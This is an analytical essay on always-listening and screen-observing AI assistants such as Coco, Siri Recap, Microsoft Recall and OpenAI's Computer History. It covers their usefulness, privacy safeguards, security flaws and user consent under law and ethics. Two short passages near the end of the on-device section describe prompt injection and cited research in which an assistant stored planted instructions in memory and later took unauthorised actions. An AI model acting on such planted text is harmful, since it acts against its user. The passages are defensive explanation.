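| Automation first | 42% | 0.037 | 0.210 | 0.523 | 0.590 |
| Eager, hands-on | 81% | 0.139 | 0.729 | 0.809 | 0.895 |
| Learning-oriented | 4% | 0.392 | 0.310 | 0.389 | 0.068 |
| Reserved, prefers drafts | 13% | 0.177 | 0.324 | 0.212 | 0.223 |
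| Average | | 0.186 | 0.393 | 0.483 | 0.444 |

Nearly all the improvement from adaptation came from the two users who wanted help most often, and a program that always offered help would have scored even higher on F1 for them. Such a program would be hard to tolerate because it would interrupt users whenever they didn't want help, but F1 gives those interruptions little weight when most offers are welcome. Ana, who would want help at 10 of 200 moments in the earlier example, is most like the learning-oriented user, for whom adaptation made no difference. But the test included only ten moments when the learning-oriented user wanted help, so more data could easily change that result.

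To measure the value of retention, the researchers also tested the models without the accumulated record of earlier activity. The adapted observer's F1 fell from 0.483 to 0.388, about the same as with the description alone. The two other models' scores fell less, from 0.433 to 0.398 and from 0.321 to 0.304.

None of these comparisons tested whether Coco needed to observe the screen continuously, because every version received screenshots. An assistant might learn from a description of Ana's preferences that she welcomes help with copying, but not that she is copying now. Shao and colleagues leave it to future work to try observing only when triggered, or at a rate that adjusts to the user's activity. They mention these options mainly as ways to save energy, but testing them could also show how much capture the assistant can do without.

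Asking people has limits too. Someone filling in a form on the first day is unlikely to think of the difference between writing new material and adding checked facts. Asking repeatedly can itself be an interruption. In the 2004 study by Fogarty and colleagues, one intern found the requests for ratings annoying and had the sensors removed early. An assistant could instead start with a short description and, after a few rejected offers, suggest a new rule for Ana to confirm or correct.

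### A week with ten people

Coco's average F1 rose from 0.199 to 0.515 in a trial in which ten people used it for a week of ordinary computer work. On the first day, Coco made no helpful suggestions to six of the ten, so its F1 for each of them was zero. All six later received suggestions they rated as helpful.

Those zeros account for much of the low starting point. If 0.199 was the average for the first day, the other four people must have averaged about 0.50 that day, close to the final average for everyone. Coco seems to have learned to make some useful offers to people who had received none. That is worthwhile, but it's a smaller improvement than if its accuracy had more than doubled for everyone.

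The trial had no control group. Nobody used a version of Coco that didn't adapt, or one that worked from a written description, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of Coco's learning from changes in the participants. People may have become more familiar with the suggestions, or had more suitable work later in the week.

The scoring makes this more important. Coco's software counted a missed need only when a participant asked for help while Coco was silent. Suppose Coco makes four welcome and four unwelcome offers in a day, and the user asks for help eight more times. Its F1 is 0.40. If the user asks only twice the next day, perhaps because the novelty has worn off, F1 rises to 0.57 even though Coco's offers are no better. The score also omits needs that people never noticed, although the case for proactive help rests largely on them. The scoring could also understate Coco's performance,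 because the software counted an offer as a false alarm if the participant didn't click on it, even if they were busy with a phone call.

While one participant was learning new material, Coco suggested quiz questions, and she liked the idea enough to keep using it. A questionnaire might have missed this preference because she hadn't thought of it before. But several participants wanted more say in what Coco learned. Its interface lets users edit or reject each rule, though the researchers turned editing off for the trial so that they could measure learning from behaviour alone. They therefore didn't test how quickly Coco would improve with a little explicit help from users.

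### Pausing at private moments

Ana may want an assistant to stop observing her when her doctor calls, however much it needs to observe for tax work. To pause by itself, the assistant would first have to observe enough to recognise that the call is private.

Filters limit what an assistant retains more than what it captures or infers. OpenAI's Atlas browser, which the company has since retired, could build memories from the pages people visited. OpenAI summarised the pages on its servers and applied filters designed to keep out details such as government identifiers and bank account numbers. Such filters work on information that the software has already collected. Coco's model also has instructions to leave unnecessary sensitive details out of its corrected descriptions, but it has to process those details to do so.

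Assistants will also fail to recognise some private moments. If Ana had two a week and the assistant recognised 90% of them, it would still record about ten a year.

Horvitz's rule for interruptions suggests a way around the problem. Suppose recording a private moment does 50 times as much harm as losing a few minutes of ordinary work from the record. The assistant should then pause whenever a moment has more than a 1 in 51 chance, or about 2%, of being private. Many phone calls would exceed that threshold, so the assistant could pause for all of them. It would need to know only that a call was in progress, which the phone already detects. Ana could turn on notes for the client call herself, but if she forgot, she would lose a useful record.

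Current products mostly leave the user to decide when observation should stop. A schedule is the least demanding method because neither Ana nor the assistant has to recognise a private moment as it happens. If she saw a therapist every Tuesday at noon, she could set observation to stop then. But she couldn't schedule a pause for her doctor's call, because the doctor rings whenever the results are ready.

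Exclusion lists work when private activity stays in its own application or website. Ana could exclude the clinic's website, and Computer History already leaves out private browsing. But if she types "scan, Thursday" in the notes application she uses for clients, she has to exclude both kinds of notes or neither. The call is on her phone, so an exclusion list on her Mac doesn't cover it.

A manual pause is the most precise method, since Ana can see the doctor's name before she answers, but it depends on her remembering to pause while she is thinking about her test results. The MacStories reviewer doubted that many people would follow OpenAI's advice to pause Computer History during calls, though pausing takes only a click in the menu bar.

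People also forget to turn things back on, as Fogarty and colleagues noted in their 2005 article. Their recording equipment avoided this problem by restarting automatically. Pressing the space bar stopped the recording for thirty minutes, and the computer gave an audible warning before it started again. The administrators could also ask the researchers to destroy a recording afterwards.

Computer History similarly lets users delete the last ten minutes, hour or day. But OpenAI's servers process the events for each ten-minute summary, so a model may already have read Ana's note before she deletes it. Deleting the last hour would also remove her record of the client call.

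An automatic pause during every call would cover Ana's conversation with the doctor, but not a note she types about the scan after hanging up. She would have to extend the pause or write the note on paper.

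## Whether on-device processing protects what is observed

Some of Ana's private moments will end up in an assistant's raw data, because the software won't recognise all of them and she won't always remember to pause the assistant. How much that matters depends partly on what happens to the data next. Someone who dislikes background monitoring might still accept it if the device kept the raw data in protected hardware, deleted it quickly, and reduced it before sending anything to a company. Apple designed Siri Recap largely around these conditions.

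### The case for protected hardware

On-device processing analyzes data on the user's own hardware, so the company need never hold the raw data, whereas a privacy policy is a promise about data the company already holds. If recordings stay on the device, the company's employees can't listen to them, and the company can't change its policy next year and start using them.

Fortuna, who extracts data from Apple devices for a living, argues in *Apple's Audio Intelligence turns your watch into something that listens all day* that if Recap works as Apple describes, there should be no audio file on the phone for a subpoena or a full copy of its storage to turn up. A smart speaker that sends sound clips to a company's servers doesn't offer this protection, even if the company has strict rules on keeping them.

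Apple also compares a Recap summary to notes a person might jot down after a conversation. If Ana wrote two lines after her client's call, nobody would call that surveillance, and a summary of similar length would reveal about as much. The comparison is weaker for a watch that summarizes every conversation it can pick up, because Ana would normally choose which ones to write down.

### From the watch to Apple's servers and back

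Suppose Ana takes the client's call on speaker while Recap is running. According to Apple, the data then goes through these steps:

1. A small model on the watch detects that people nearby are talking. 9to5Mac's *Apple details how Apple Watch’s new Audio Intelligence features work* quotes Apple's privacy paper, which explains that this model doesn't transcribe or record anything.
2. The audio flows into a buffer in the watch's Secure Exclave, a compartment of the chip that apps, the operating system and Apple can't read. New sound continuously overwrites the old.
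3. The exclave encrypts the audio and sends it to a matching exclave in Ana's iPhone. The encryption keys are tied to the two devices and change over time, as Privacy Guides' *New "Siri Recap" Feature for Apple Watches Can Create Summaries* (2026) explains.
4. The phone's exclave decrypts and transcribes the audio, then condenses the transcript to less than half its length. Both devices delete the audio once they have processed it.
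5. The phone encrypts the condensed text and sends it, with some information about the situation, to Private Cloud Compute, the servers Apple built for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone.
6. A model on those servers writes the summary. The servers encrypt it, return it to the phone and watch, and delete their copy.

The audio leaves the watch in step 3 but stays on Ana's own devices, where Recap processes it. In step 5, Recap sends an account of the conversation to a server, which writes the summaries. Apple may not always need the server. The model that decides when Coco should offer help is small enough to run on a good laptop, though a phone has less memory and battery power.

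The extra information in step 5 can include calendar entries, what is playing, and a general label for the place, such as "home" or "grocery store". Fortuna notes that Apple excludes precise GPS coordinates. A calendar entry that names a clinic could still reveal more than coordinates would.

Apple says that in step 4 the phone removes filler, repetition and signs of tone but keeps the topics. This shortens a conversation much more than it protects its contents. If Ana's doctor said 400 words to her on speakerphone, the phone could send up to 199 of them, and the diagnosis and scan date might take ten words.

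### What outsiders can check

Apple lets outside researchers inspect Private Cloud Compute and publishes the software its servers run. Apple devices are supposed to send data only to servers running software that Apple has approved. In Six Colors' *Should your Apple Watch always be listening?* (2026), Glenn Fleishman, who has studied Apple's privacy and security for nearly 30 years, found this reassuring, partly because Apple had specified exactly what researchers could examine. Fleishman still had social and legal concerns about Recap.

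Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* describes a serious flaw that a researcher found in how a server unpacked software as it started up. In Apple's test environment, the researcher used the flaw to send the server's activity records to an outside computer. The records included which app had made a request and how long the request was. The report lists no text from the requests among the exposed data.

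The researcher also found that a server altered in this way could pass the check that devices use to confirm what a server is running. The check covered the approved software but not some files that could change how that software behaved. Apple fixed the flaw and paid the researcher $150,000. The researcher could find the flaw because Apple had given outsiders the means to look for it, which counts in favour of its approach. But until the fix, a phone could have accepted an altered server as genuine.

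Apple has since made the system larger and harder to inspect. It announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that some of its most demanding AI features would run in Google's data centres, on hardware from Nvidia and Intel as well as Google. Apple keeps control of the software and promises researchers the same access. The announcement doesn't mention Recap, so Ana can't tell from it whose data centre her client's conversation passes through.

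Inspecting these servers also can't establish that a device sends nothing elsewhere. *AppleStorm* (Magid, 2025) traced which Apple servers received data from an earlier version of Siri and found that some data about messages and active apps went to servers outside Private Cloud Compute. The research predates Recap, so it can't show where Recap's data goes, but it is a good reason for outsiders to examine a device's network traffic as well as the servers Apple invites them to inspect.

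Ana can make a limited check herself. Apple lets iPhone users export a log of the requests their phone has sent to Private Cloud Compute, including those that began on a watch. The log would help her find out whether Recap had sent something during the doctor's call, but it couldn't confirm that the watch had deleted the audio. Fortuna's favourable judgment about the deletion is an inference from Apple's paper, and Fortuna treats a company's claim to have no access as something to verify.

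### Recall's unprotected store

Microsoft Recall met one of the three conditions from the start, because it analysed and kept its snapshots on the user's own computer. Before Recall's planned release in June 2024, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont examined a test version and found that it stored text it read from the screen in an ordinary database with no encryption of its own. Windows encrypted the whole disk, which would protect the data on a stolen laptop that was switched off, but while the user was logged in, a malicious program could open the database like any other file.

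Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, released a free tool called TotalRecall that copied and searched the database. Malware that steals saved passwords was already common, and Recall would have let it steal months of the user's activity too.

Microsoft redesigned Recall's storage before its general release. Recall now encrypts its snapshots, and the computer's security chip protects the keys. Software can decrypt the snapshots only inside an isolated part of memory, after the user signs in with Windows Hello, which recognises a face, fingerprint or PIN. Negi and Beshane (2026) note in *PerceptFence* that early versions did nothing to keep sensitive content out of the store, and Microsoft added a filter after public criticism.

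In December 2024, Tom's Hardware reported that a preview version of Recall had saved a card number typed into Notepad and a social security number entered in a loan application, despite the filter. The Register found similar failures in August 2025, after the general release. Beaumont also tested the redesigned version that year and found that a PIN was enough to open the timeline once the user had set Recall up, so a relative who knew the PIN could get in without a face or fingerprint scan.

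In April 2026, Hagenah released a new version of the tool. Hagenah considered the encrypted store sound. However, Recall has to decrypt snapshots to show them to the user, and it passed the decrypted snapshots to a less protected program for display. Malicious software already running in the user's account could wait for the user to unlock Recall and then read the data. Microsoft examined the report and concluded that this didn't bypass any of the protections it had promised.

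The redesign made Recall much safer, since malware can no longer simply copy a readable file. An attacker may now have to wait until Ana opens the timeline. But protected hardware can't fully protect a record while its owner is looking at it, and Ana has to look at hers sometimes for it to be useful.

Filters have a different weakness because they can miss private details and also remove text that an assistant needs. Negi and Beshane tested this with 480 artificial screens of the kind a software developer might share with an assistant. Their own filter removed 92% of the 968 passwords, keys and personal details that a computer could read from the screens. Presidio, a widely used open-source tool, removed 58%. On kinds of screen that they had held back for the final test, their filter removed 97% of such details but kept only 76% of the text that an assistant would need for its task.

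Many of those secrets have a recognisable format, such as a string of digits. A filter strict enough to catch "scan, Thursday" would probably remove much of Ana's ordinary work too.

### Memories in plain text

OpenAI's assistants store memories on the user's computer but process the raw data on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI said it didn't keep Chronicle's screenshots after processing unless the law required it, and the same exception applies to Computer History's events, as The Next Web reports.

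| Assistant | Where software analyses raw data | What the company's servers receive | What stays on the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siri Recap | Watch and phone | Condensed text and some context | Summaries, with end-to-end encryption when they sync |
| Recall, since its redesign | The user's PC | No snapshots | Encrypted snapshots |
| Chronicle (since replaced) | OpenAI's servers | Selected screenshots, text from them, timings and file locations | Unencrypted text memories |
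| Computer History | OpenAI's servers | Input events | Unencrypted text memories |

OpenAI warned Chronicle's users that it stored memories unencrypted and that other programs on the computer could read them. The Next Web points out that this didn't change with Computer History. Any program running under Ana's account on the Mac could open the files, much as malware could open Recall's database in 2024. The lack of encryption also makes the files easy for Ana to read and correct. An encrypted store with a good editor could protect the memories and keep them easy to correct, but the editor would have to decrypt them to show them to her.

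The memories also leave the computer when ChatGPT uses them. If Ana asks for help with a late report and ChatGPT finds the scan in a memory file, that part of the memory goes to OpenAI as background for the conversation. OpenAI doesn't train its models on the memory files directly, but it may train them on a chat that includes material from a memory, depending on the user's settings. A sentence about Ana's health or her client's finances could therefore enter OpenAI's training data without her having typed it into a chat. She can prevent this by turning off training on her chats, if she knows that they can include material from her memories.

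OpenAI also warned that Chronicle increased the risk of prompt injection, in which someone puts instructions for an AI into material it will read, such as a web page, and the AI follows them as if they came from the user. An assistant that reads whatever appears on the screen will read more of these planted instructions than one that reads only what the user gives it. OpenAI gives a similar warning for Computer History, even though it takes no screenshots.

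On-device processing does little to prevent these attacks, because the harmful text arrives the same way as everything else the assistant observes. A model running entirely on Ana's laptop could follow a hostile instruction as readily as one in a data centre. Memory can prolong the attack. Negi and Beshane cite research in which an assistant saved instructions to its long-term memory and followed them in later sessions, taking unauthorised actions when the original page was gone.

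### The harms that remain

On-device processing mainly limits what the company itself can see. It also makes it harder to steal many people's data at once. An attacker who breaks into a central archive may get recordings from a million people, but if each person's data stays on their own device, the attacker has to reach each device. Recall's first design showed that this protection can be weak, because malware already on many computers can copy the same file from each one.

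End-to-end encryption keeps Apple and anyone who intercepts Ana's summaries from reading them, but it doesn't stop other people who use her devices. Her phone shows the summaries to anyone who can unlock it, so a partner who knows her passcode could read about the scan.

Legal demands can also reach what the assistant keeps. Apple points out that it has no Recap recording to hand over and can't decrypt the summaries Ana has synced. But Ana can read them, so in a dispute over her tax advice, a court could order her to produce any that mention the client. Automatic deletion helps only until a lawsuit looks likely. American courts generally expect people to keep relevant records from then on, so she might have to save summaries she would rather let expire.

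An assistant can also infer things about Ana that nobody told it. A call from a clinic, the word "scan" and a free Thursday morning could lead it to record that she is probably ill. It could do this entirely on the device, and that conclusion would be more sensitive than any of the three facts behind it.

### When the recording is gone

Deleting a recording protects Ana from someone playing it back, but it doesn't remove what the assistant has already learned from it. Bot Mutiny's *Apple Watch Siri Recap Summarized Conversations the Wearer Wasn't Part Of* (2026) describes a test by Joseph Cox, a reporter for 404 Media, who wore the watch over a holiday weekend. Recap summarised a therapy session Cox's partner was having nearby. According to Apple's description of the design, the devices had deleted the audio by then, but Cox could still read what the session was supposedly about.

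The partner read the summary and said it didn't accurately reflect the session. They couldn't check who was right because there was no recording. The summary was the only record left, apart from the memories of the people who were there. Apple advises users to confirm important details with those people, but it's hard to see how Cox could have done that with a therapist.

Summaries can contain specific details, although Apple calls them "high-level". Cox (2026), in *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says*, found that one summary included how a barista got a video game cheaply, and another included the city where a stranger's girlfriend's family lived. Apple warns that its automatic filter may miss sensitive information, and neither detail belongs to a category Apple has said it tries to remove.

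Recap can delete summaries after as little as a day, so a mistake about the therapy session needn't stay on record for years. But users can also export a summary to another app, such as Notes, where it could last indefinitely. So although Apple promises to delete audio immediately, Ana still knows little about how long a record of her conversation will exist.

Cox concluded that Apple had attempted "a cryptographic solution to a fundamental societal problem" (quoted in Slashdot's *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says*, 2026). This criticism is fair in that encryption can't make a summary welcome to the person it describes. But it gives Apple too little credit for removing the recording, which could have done more damage than an inaccurate summary.

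### What the safeguards do to the notes

Several reviewers found Recap's notes too thin or confused to be much use. Bergmann (2026), in *Siri Recap im Alltagstest*, reports on a week-long test by Natalie Lung of Bloomberg. Lung had Recap summarise Apple's quarterly earnings call, and it produced 16 bullet points. They left out the company's new folding phone and missed supply shortages and memory prices, which speakers had raised several times. Recap got the figures right but often omitted what they referred to.

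Recap also combined short conversations with different colleagues into one note. Apple deliberately doesn't label speakers, so Lung had no easy way to separate the conversations afterwards. If Ana spoke to two clients in a row, her note might not show which client a deduction belonged to, and she would have to call both to find out.

Recap doesn't learn the wearer's voice, and Victoria Song of The Verge found that it had trouble telling when the wearer was in a conversation as a result. Her watch summarised TikTok videos playing on her phone as if they were part of her life (Tangermann, 2026, *New Apple Watch Listens to Every Intimate Conversation*).

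MacRumors' *Siri Recap Hands-On* (2026) similarly concluded after two weeks that the privacy safeguards limited the feature's usefulness. AppleInsider's *Hands on* (2026) also found the privacy boundaries clear but the features unconvincing after a day. These were individual reviews of test software, and Apple could improve the notes before a wider release. They also don't show which problems came from the safeguards and which from ordinary language model mistakes. Leaving out speaker labels makes two conversations harder to tell apart, but a better model might have mentioned the folding phone in the same 16 bullet points.

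Lung also tried Amazon's Bee, a wristband that costs about $50 and keeps much more detailed notes than Recap. If Ana found Recap's notes too vague for her work, she might switch to a device like Bee, and Apple's safeguards would no longer protect her or her clients.

Collecting less about the wearer can mean collecting more about other people. A watch that recognized Ana's voice could ignore conversations in which she didn't speak. The same filter might have kept the therapy session out of Cox's summaries and the TikTok videos out of Song's. It would also skip a lecture Ana wanted notes on, unless she asked for them. Apple would have to store a voice profile, which is itself sensitive, but could keep it on her devices, as iPhones already do with the face data used for unlocking.

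## Whether a user can consent to inference that runs unattended

Encryption and quick deletion limit who can read Ana's data, but they don't show that she agreed to its collection. Suppose she switched her assistant on in March and didn't open the settings again before her doctor rang in November. The assistant's maker can cite her switching it on as proof of consent, and for most of those months Ana would probably agree. It is less clear that in March she consented to the assistant making a note about a scan nobody had ordered yet.

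### Testing Ana's click

Lawyers and ethicists broadly agree that valid consent has to be informed, specific and freely given. People also have to express it by a clear act and be able to withdraw it.

Ana turned on a switch that was off by default, so her choice was clear. Tech Brew's *The AI privacy problem we're opting into* contrasts Computer History's opt-in with Google's announcement that it may train AI on media people upload to Search and Maps unless they opt out. Ana also chose freely, since she could have refused and kept using ChatGPT. She would have had less freedom if her employer had wanted her to use the assistant.

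Whether the click was informed is harder to judge. Ana knew that the assistant would log what she typed and write memories from it, but not that one of those memories would concern her health. Tech Brew argues that consumers still don't understand what they give up, and cites a Washington Post analysis of almost 50,000 ChatGPT conversations that found people disclosing medical information and family disputes. But some of those people may have understood the risk and accepted it, as Tech Brew acknowledges. They also chose to tell ChatGPT these things, whereas Ana typed "scan, Thursday" into her own notes.

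Ana's consent wasn't very specific either. In *Are AI Assistants built for us or to exploit us?*, the campaign group Privacy International demands that companies use data only for limited purposes that people know about and have agreed to. Ana wanted help with her work, but she switched on a memory of whatever she did in the applications she had included, and that description rules out very little.

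Ana can withdraw consent by turning the assistant off and deleting its memories, but complete deletion is hard to build. Early versions of REMORA, the assistant for people with memory difficulties, spread each memory across three databases. If a deletion failed in one of them, the assistant could still retrieve the memory from there. Jawaid and colleagues moved everything into a single database so that deleting a record would also remove whatever the software had derived from it. Even complete deletion can't recall an email that Ana has already sent to her client based on the memory.

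### The sceptical argument

Sceptics can grant that Ana acted freely and clearly and still deny that she consented to the note about her scan. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People consent to something only if they know what they are agreeing to.
2. Nobody can list in advance what an assistant will infer.
3. The assistant's maker treats one early click as agreement to everything the assistant infers afterwards.
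4. The click therefore doesn't authorise those inferences.

At Coco's rate of 1,280 judgments in a working day, one click would cover 320,000 of them over 250 days.

Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum explain in *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (2014) why a longer privacy notice wouldn't help much. A notice short enough to read leaves out the details that matter, while one that includes them is too long and technical for most people. They call this the transparency paradox. They also point out that what a company can infer about one person depends on what it has learned from others. Ana couldn't work out what a model might infer about her even from a complete list of her keystrokes. If she typed that a clinic had called, a model trained on other people's writing might infer that she is ill.

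The legal scholar Daniel Solove makes a similar argument about how small disclosures add up in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013). People decide about one piece of data at a time, but harm often comes from combining pieces months later in a way they could not have predicted. Ana might reasonably see no risk in an assistant knowing that she is free on Thursday, or that a clinic has her number. Solove adds that even a careful person deals with too many companies to weigh each one properly.

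In *An Informed View on Consent for UbiComp* (2013), Ewa Luger and Tom Rodden considered computing built into people's surroundings, where users may never see a screen on which to agree to anything. They argued that designers should treat consent as a continuing process, because a system's uses can change after a user agrees. In *An emerging tool kit for attaining informed consent in UbiComp* (2014), Moran, Luger and Rodden called existing methods of obtaining consent "outdated and inappropriate" for such systems.

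### Hiring a human assistant

The premise that people must know what they are agreeing to is open to challenge. If it means knowing every detail, hardly any consent is valid. A patient can validly consent to a blood test without knowing what it will find.

Suppose Ana hired a human assistant, Tom, to sit in her office and help with clients. She couldn't list everything Tom would overhear or work out about her, but her consent to having him there would still be valid, because she would be agreeing to a kind of activity and most of what he learned would be the kind of thing she expected. If Tom noticed that she always copied figures by hand, she would have little reason to complain that she hadn't authorised him to notice it.

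An AI assistant is more like a human observer than a tape recorder is. *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships*, a philosophy paper, points out that debates about privacy usually treat people or institutions as the threat. It considers whether AI systems might also function as observers that interpret what they take in, and argues that they could do this without being conscious.

But Ana's agreement with Tom works partly because he would know what it doesn't cover. When her doctor rang, Tom would probably leave the room or at least pretend not to listen, and he wouldn't write the scan into a client's file. Ana could also see him sitting there, which would remind her to take the call elsewhere. Barocas and Nissenbaum similarly argue that patients can consent to treatment they only roughly understand, because a signature waives only a few protections and doctors still have duties that no consent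 form mentions.

The reply therefore succeeds for Ana's tax work, where she and the assistant's maker could both roughly describe the kind of thing the assistant would learn. It is much weaker for the doctor's call. An assistant could earn the same broad permission as Tom if it reliably stopped where he would, but current assistants can't recognise every private moment.

Defenders of early consent can also point out that users can limit what the assistant observes and withdraw consent later. If Ana includes only her accounting software, most of what the assistant infers will be about accounts, so she needs less foresight in March. If it writes something she dislikes, she can delete the memory and narrow the scope further. Deleting the note about the scan works well if she finds it that evening, but badly if she first learns of it from a client who has read about it. The right to withdraw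 is most useful to users who can see what the assistant has inferred.

Solove also argues against taking the sceptical conclusion too far. If regulators decided that nobody could validly agree to background inference, they would take the choice away from people who understand it well enough and want it, such as the two Gumbo participants who asked to keep using the software. He calls this the consent dilemma, because protecting people from poor choices can also deny them the freedom to choose. The evidence better supports a more modest conclusion, that Ana's click can authorise ordinary inferences about her work, but a company needs something more before it can treat her medical call the same way.

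### Asking again

One remedy is to ask for consent more than once, or to let the user set limits at the start. The table shows how the main options apply to the doctor's call.

| Method | When Ana decides | What happens when her doctor rings | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time opt-in | Once, in March | The assistant keeps observing | She can't foresee the call |
| Schedule | Once, with limits on time or place | It keeps observing if the call falls within the limits | Private calls come during working hours |
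| Periodic renewal | Every month, for example | It keeps observing, on the strength of a recent click | She may renew without thinking |
| Runtime permission | When the assistant is about to use the data | It asks her | It interrupts, and may already have heard |
| Opt-in for each conversation | Before the conversation | It does nothing unless she starts it | She may forget to start it when she wants notes |

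Apple lets people limit Siri Recap by time or place, such as "only at work", and the watch notifies them when a schedule turns it on or off. The notice reminds Ana of a choice she may have forgotten, but she can't set a schedule around a call from her doctor that she doesn't expect.

Periodic renewal, unlike the other methods, lets a user decide again after seeing what the assistant has inferred. In March, Ana could only read a description of the assistant. By April she could look through a month of its memories, which would tell her far more than a privacy notice, and make a better-informed decision about whether to continue. Renewal would take only 12 clicks a year, but if the request showed her no examples, she would probably click through it as quickly as any other. Renewal also wouldn't have helped with the scan, since she couldn't have foreseen it from the October memories.

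### An experiment with runtime permissions

A runtime permission is a request for consent made just before data is used, rather than at installation. It comes closest to answering the sceptical argument, because Ana would know what she was agreeing to. Malkin, Wagner and Egelman (2022), in *Runtime Permissions for Privacy in Proactive Intelligent Assistants*, tested the idea on 23 pairs of people who knew each other, mostly couples and relatives.

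Each pair joined a video call and talked about cooking dinner, plans for the weekend and a holiday. A researcher simulated an assistant called Alva by listening to the call and showing relevant information on a shared screen, such as the weather or ticket prices. Typing the searches and pasting in the results took between 5 and 25 seconds. Before using something the pair had said, Alva showed a request and rang a bell, and they answered aloud.

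Participants tried three versions of Alva. They used the first for five minutes, and it asked for permission every time. They then used the other two for ten minutes each, in random order. In the "Rules" version, they could also choose to always allow or always deny a type of request, such as giving the calendar access to dates. In the "Learning" version, Alva asked only once or twice for each app and then appeared to have learned what they wanted.

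The researchers also planted apps that misbehaved. During the conversations, an app for bedtime stories, celebrity gossip or a light bulb suddenly requested the last thing someone had said. Participants allowed fewer than a quarter of these requests but most of the others, so people could use the permissions to catch an obvious intrusion. When they did let a misbehaving app through, it was mainly because they weren't paying attention or had got used to approving requests.

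All the participants found it annoying when Alva asked every time. A slight majority preferred Learning to Rules, but neither worked well enough for the researchers to recommend it for a real product. The Rules version confused nearly half the participants. Some didn't know whether "always allow" applied to one app or to the words they had just spoken, and others assumed it would expire at the end of the day.

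Rules also have the same problem as the early click. If Ana let her calendar always use dates so that it would catch clients' deadlines, the rule would cover the date of her scan too.

An assistant that learns a user's privacy preferences from their past answers can spare them confusing choices, but it can also misread those answers. Participants more often refused a request because they didn't need the service than because they objected to sharing the information. A model trained on these refusals couldn't easily distinguish the two reasons. If Ana refused driving directions to a client's office because she knew the way, the assistant might infer that she wanted to keep the address private.

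Many participants said they would rather let Alva approve everything automatically and check its decisions later. But when they could check decisions in the Rules and Learning sessions, only a minority did, mostly out of curiosity. Participants had little to worry about while planning a holiday for ten minutes, so real users might check more often. Malkin and colleagues doubted this, because owners of existing voice assistants seldom review their records either.

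### What the permissions left out

Malkin and colleagues assumed that users trusted the company running the assistant, Alva, with all their speech. The permissions controlled what other companies' apps could send over the internet after Alva had heard the conversation and an app had picked out the relevant words. They didn't limit what Alva itself heard or inferred, which worried several participants. When the researchers asked participants to imagine reading out a credit card number near the device, only one thought the permissions would be enough protection. Others said they would unplug it or go to another room.

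The assistant could ask Ana for permission only after it had processed at least some of the doctor's call. The request could also do harm if it included the words to be shared, as Alva's requests did when they asked whether the weather app could share "Hawaii". A request on Ana's computer to use "scan, Thursday" would show those words to the colleague standing behind her.

The study supports runtime permissions more strongly for actions than for listening. Participants were much more worried about what the assistant might do, such as buying something or messaging a friend, than about what would happen to their data. Such actions are rarer than inferences, and people can judge a proposed email much more easily than a request to analyse a sentence. The researchers recommended that assistants ask for approval before any action with consequences beyond showing information on a screen.

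They also recommended that the assistant block financial and other sensitive topics by default, and listen continuously only during conversations for which the user had turned it on. Ana would then turn the assistant on for the client call, and it wouldn't listen to the doctor's call unless she forgot to turn it off. Forgetting is a real risk, since five participants admitted they would forget to turn off an always-listening assistant.

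The paper is inconsistent about how much participants minded constant listening. The researchers write in their interview findings that it didn't bother participants on the whole and that only a couple objected to it in general, but in their recommendations they write that most were uncomfortable with it. They base their recommendation to turn listening on for each conversation partly on the second claim, so the evidence for it is weaker than it appears. Turning listening on this way would still be a cautious default for Ana, who has confidential calls all week.

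The participants were probably more open to these devices than most people. All had volunteered for a recorded interview, and 65% used a smart speaker. Only two mentioned wanting to protect medical information, but the participants had been talking about recipes and flights. The study doesn't show what people would choose after a call like Ana's.

### Consent fatigue

Every extra request makes consent more specific but also takes some of the user's attention. If Coco asked Ana's permission for each of its 1,280 daily judgments, answering at five seconds each would take her an hour and 47 minutes a day, and she would stop reading the requests long before she finished.

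People paid little attention to permission requests even when phones made them much less often. Early versions of Android listed an app's permissions before installation, but research that Malkin and colleagues cite found that only 17% of users paid attention to the list. Phone makers then began asking when an app first tried to use something such as the camera or location. This drew more attention to the request, but one answer still covered all later uses.

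In *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Primal Wijesekera and colleagues recorded when apps on 36 people's phones used protected data over a week, and then asked the owners about some of those occasions. Participants would have liked to block more than a third of them, and at least 80% would have blocked at least one. Their answers depended on the situation, including whether they were using the app at the time. This is good evidence for the sceptics, because it shows that people who agree to an app's access in general object to many particular uses of it. Asking permission for every use wouldn't have been practical either.

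Developers could have the assistant ask for consent only when something important changes. It could ask once when Ana's phone rings, then stay silent until she hangs up. That morning, it would have asked twice, once for the client's call and once for the doctor's. It could also treat an ignored question as a "no", so she wouldn't have to respond while her doctor was waiting.

### Consent under European law

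Two EU laws apply to an assistant like Ana's. The ePrivacy Directive covers access to her device, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers what companies do with personal data.

Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, the rule behind cookie banners, requires consent before anyone stores information on a user's device or reads information already there. Consent isn't required when the storage or reading is strictly necessary to provide a service the user has explicitly requested. In July 2021 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy regulators, finished guidelines applying the rule to voice assistants. Fox Rothschild's *European Privacy Guidelines Issued For Virtual Voice Assistants* explains that the rule covers an assistant whenever it stores or reads information on the speaker, television or other device it runs on.

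Under the EDPB's guidelines on voice assistants, an assistant needs no separate consent to carry out a spoken request, but it does need consent to use the device's data for other purposes. CMS's *EDPB Guidelines on Virtual Voice Assistants* reports that, under the draft, companies already needed consent to build advertising profiles and were advised to delete mistaken recordings as soon as they noticed them. The advice on deletion suits an assistant that waits for its name, because a recording made without the name is plainly a mistake, but a background assistant that records a note about Ana's scan is working as designed.

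OpenAI could argue that by turning on Computer History, Ana explicitly requested a service that consists of logging her activity. On a stricter reading, she requested answers about her work, and a log of her medical notes isn't strictly necessary to provide them. OpenAI asks users to opt in either way, but if the law requires consent, the opt-in has to meet the GDPR's standard.

Article 4(11) of the GDPR requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and the person has to express it by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Under Article 7, a company must be able to prove it obtained consent, must ask in plain language, and must make withdrawing as easy as agreeing. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier processing unlawful, so if Ana turned the assistant off in December, her consent would still cover November.

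Consent is also only one of six legal grounds the GDPR gives companies for processing ordinary personal data. Others include performing a contract with the user and pursuing a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the harm to her. A company might not need Ana's consent for much of what the assistant infers about her tax work, even if the sceptics are right about her click.

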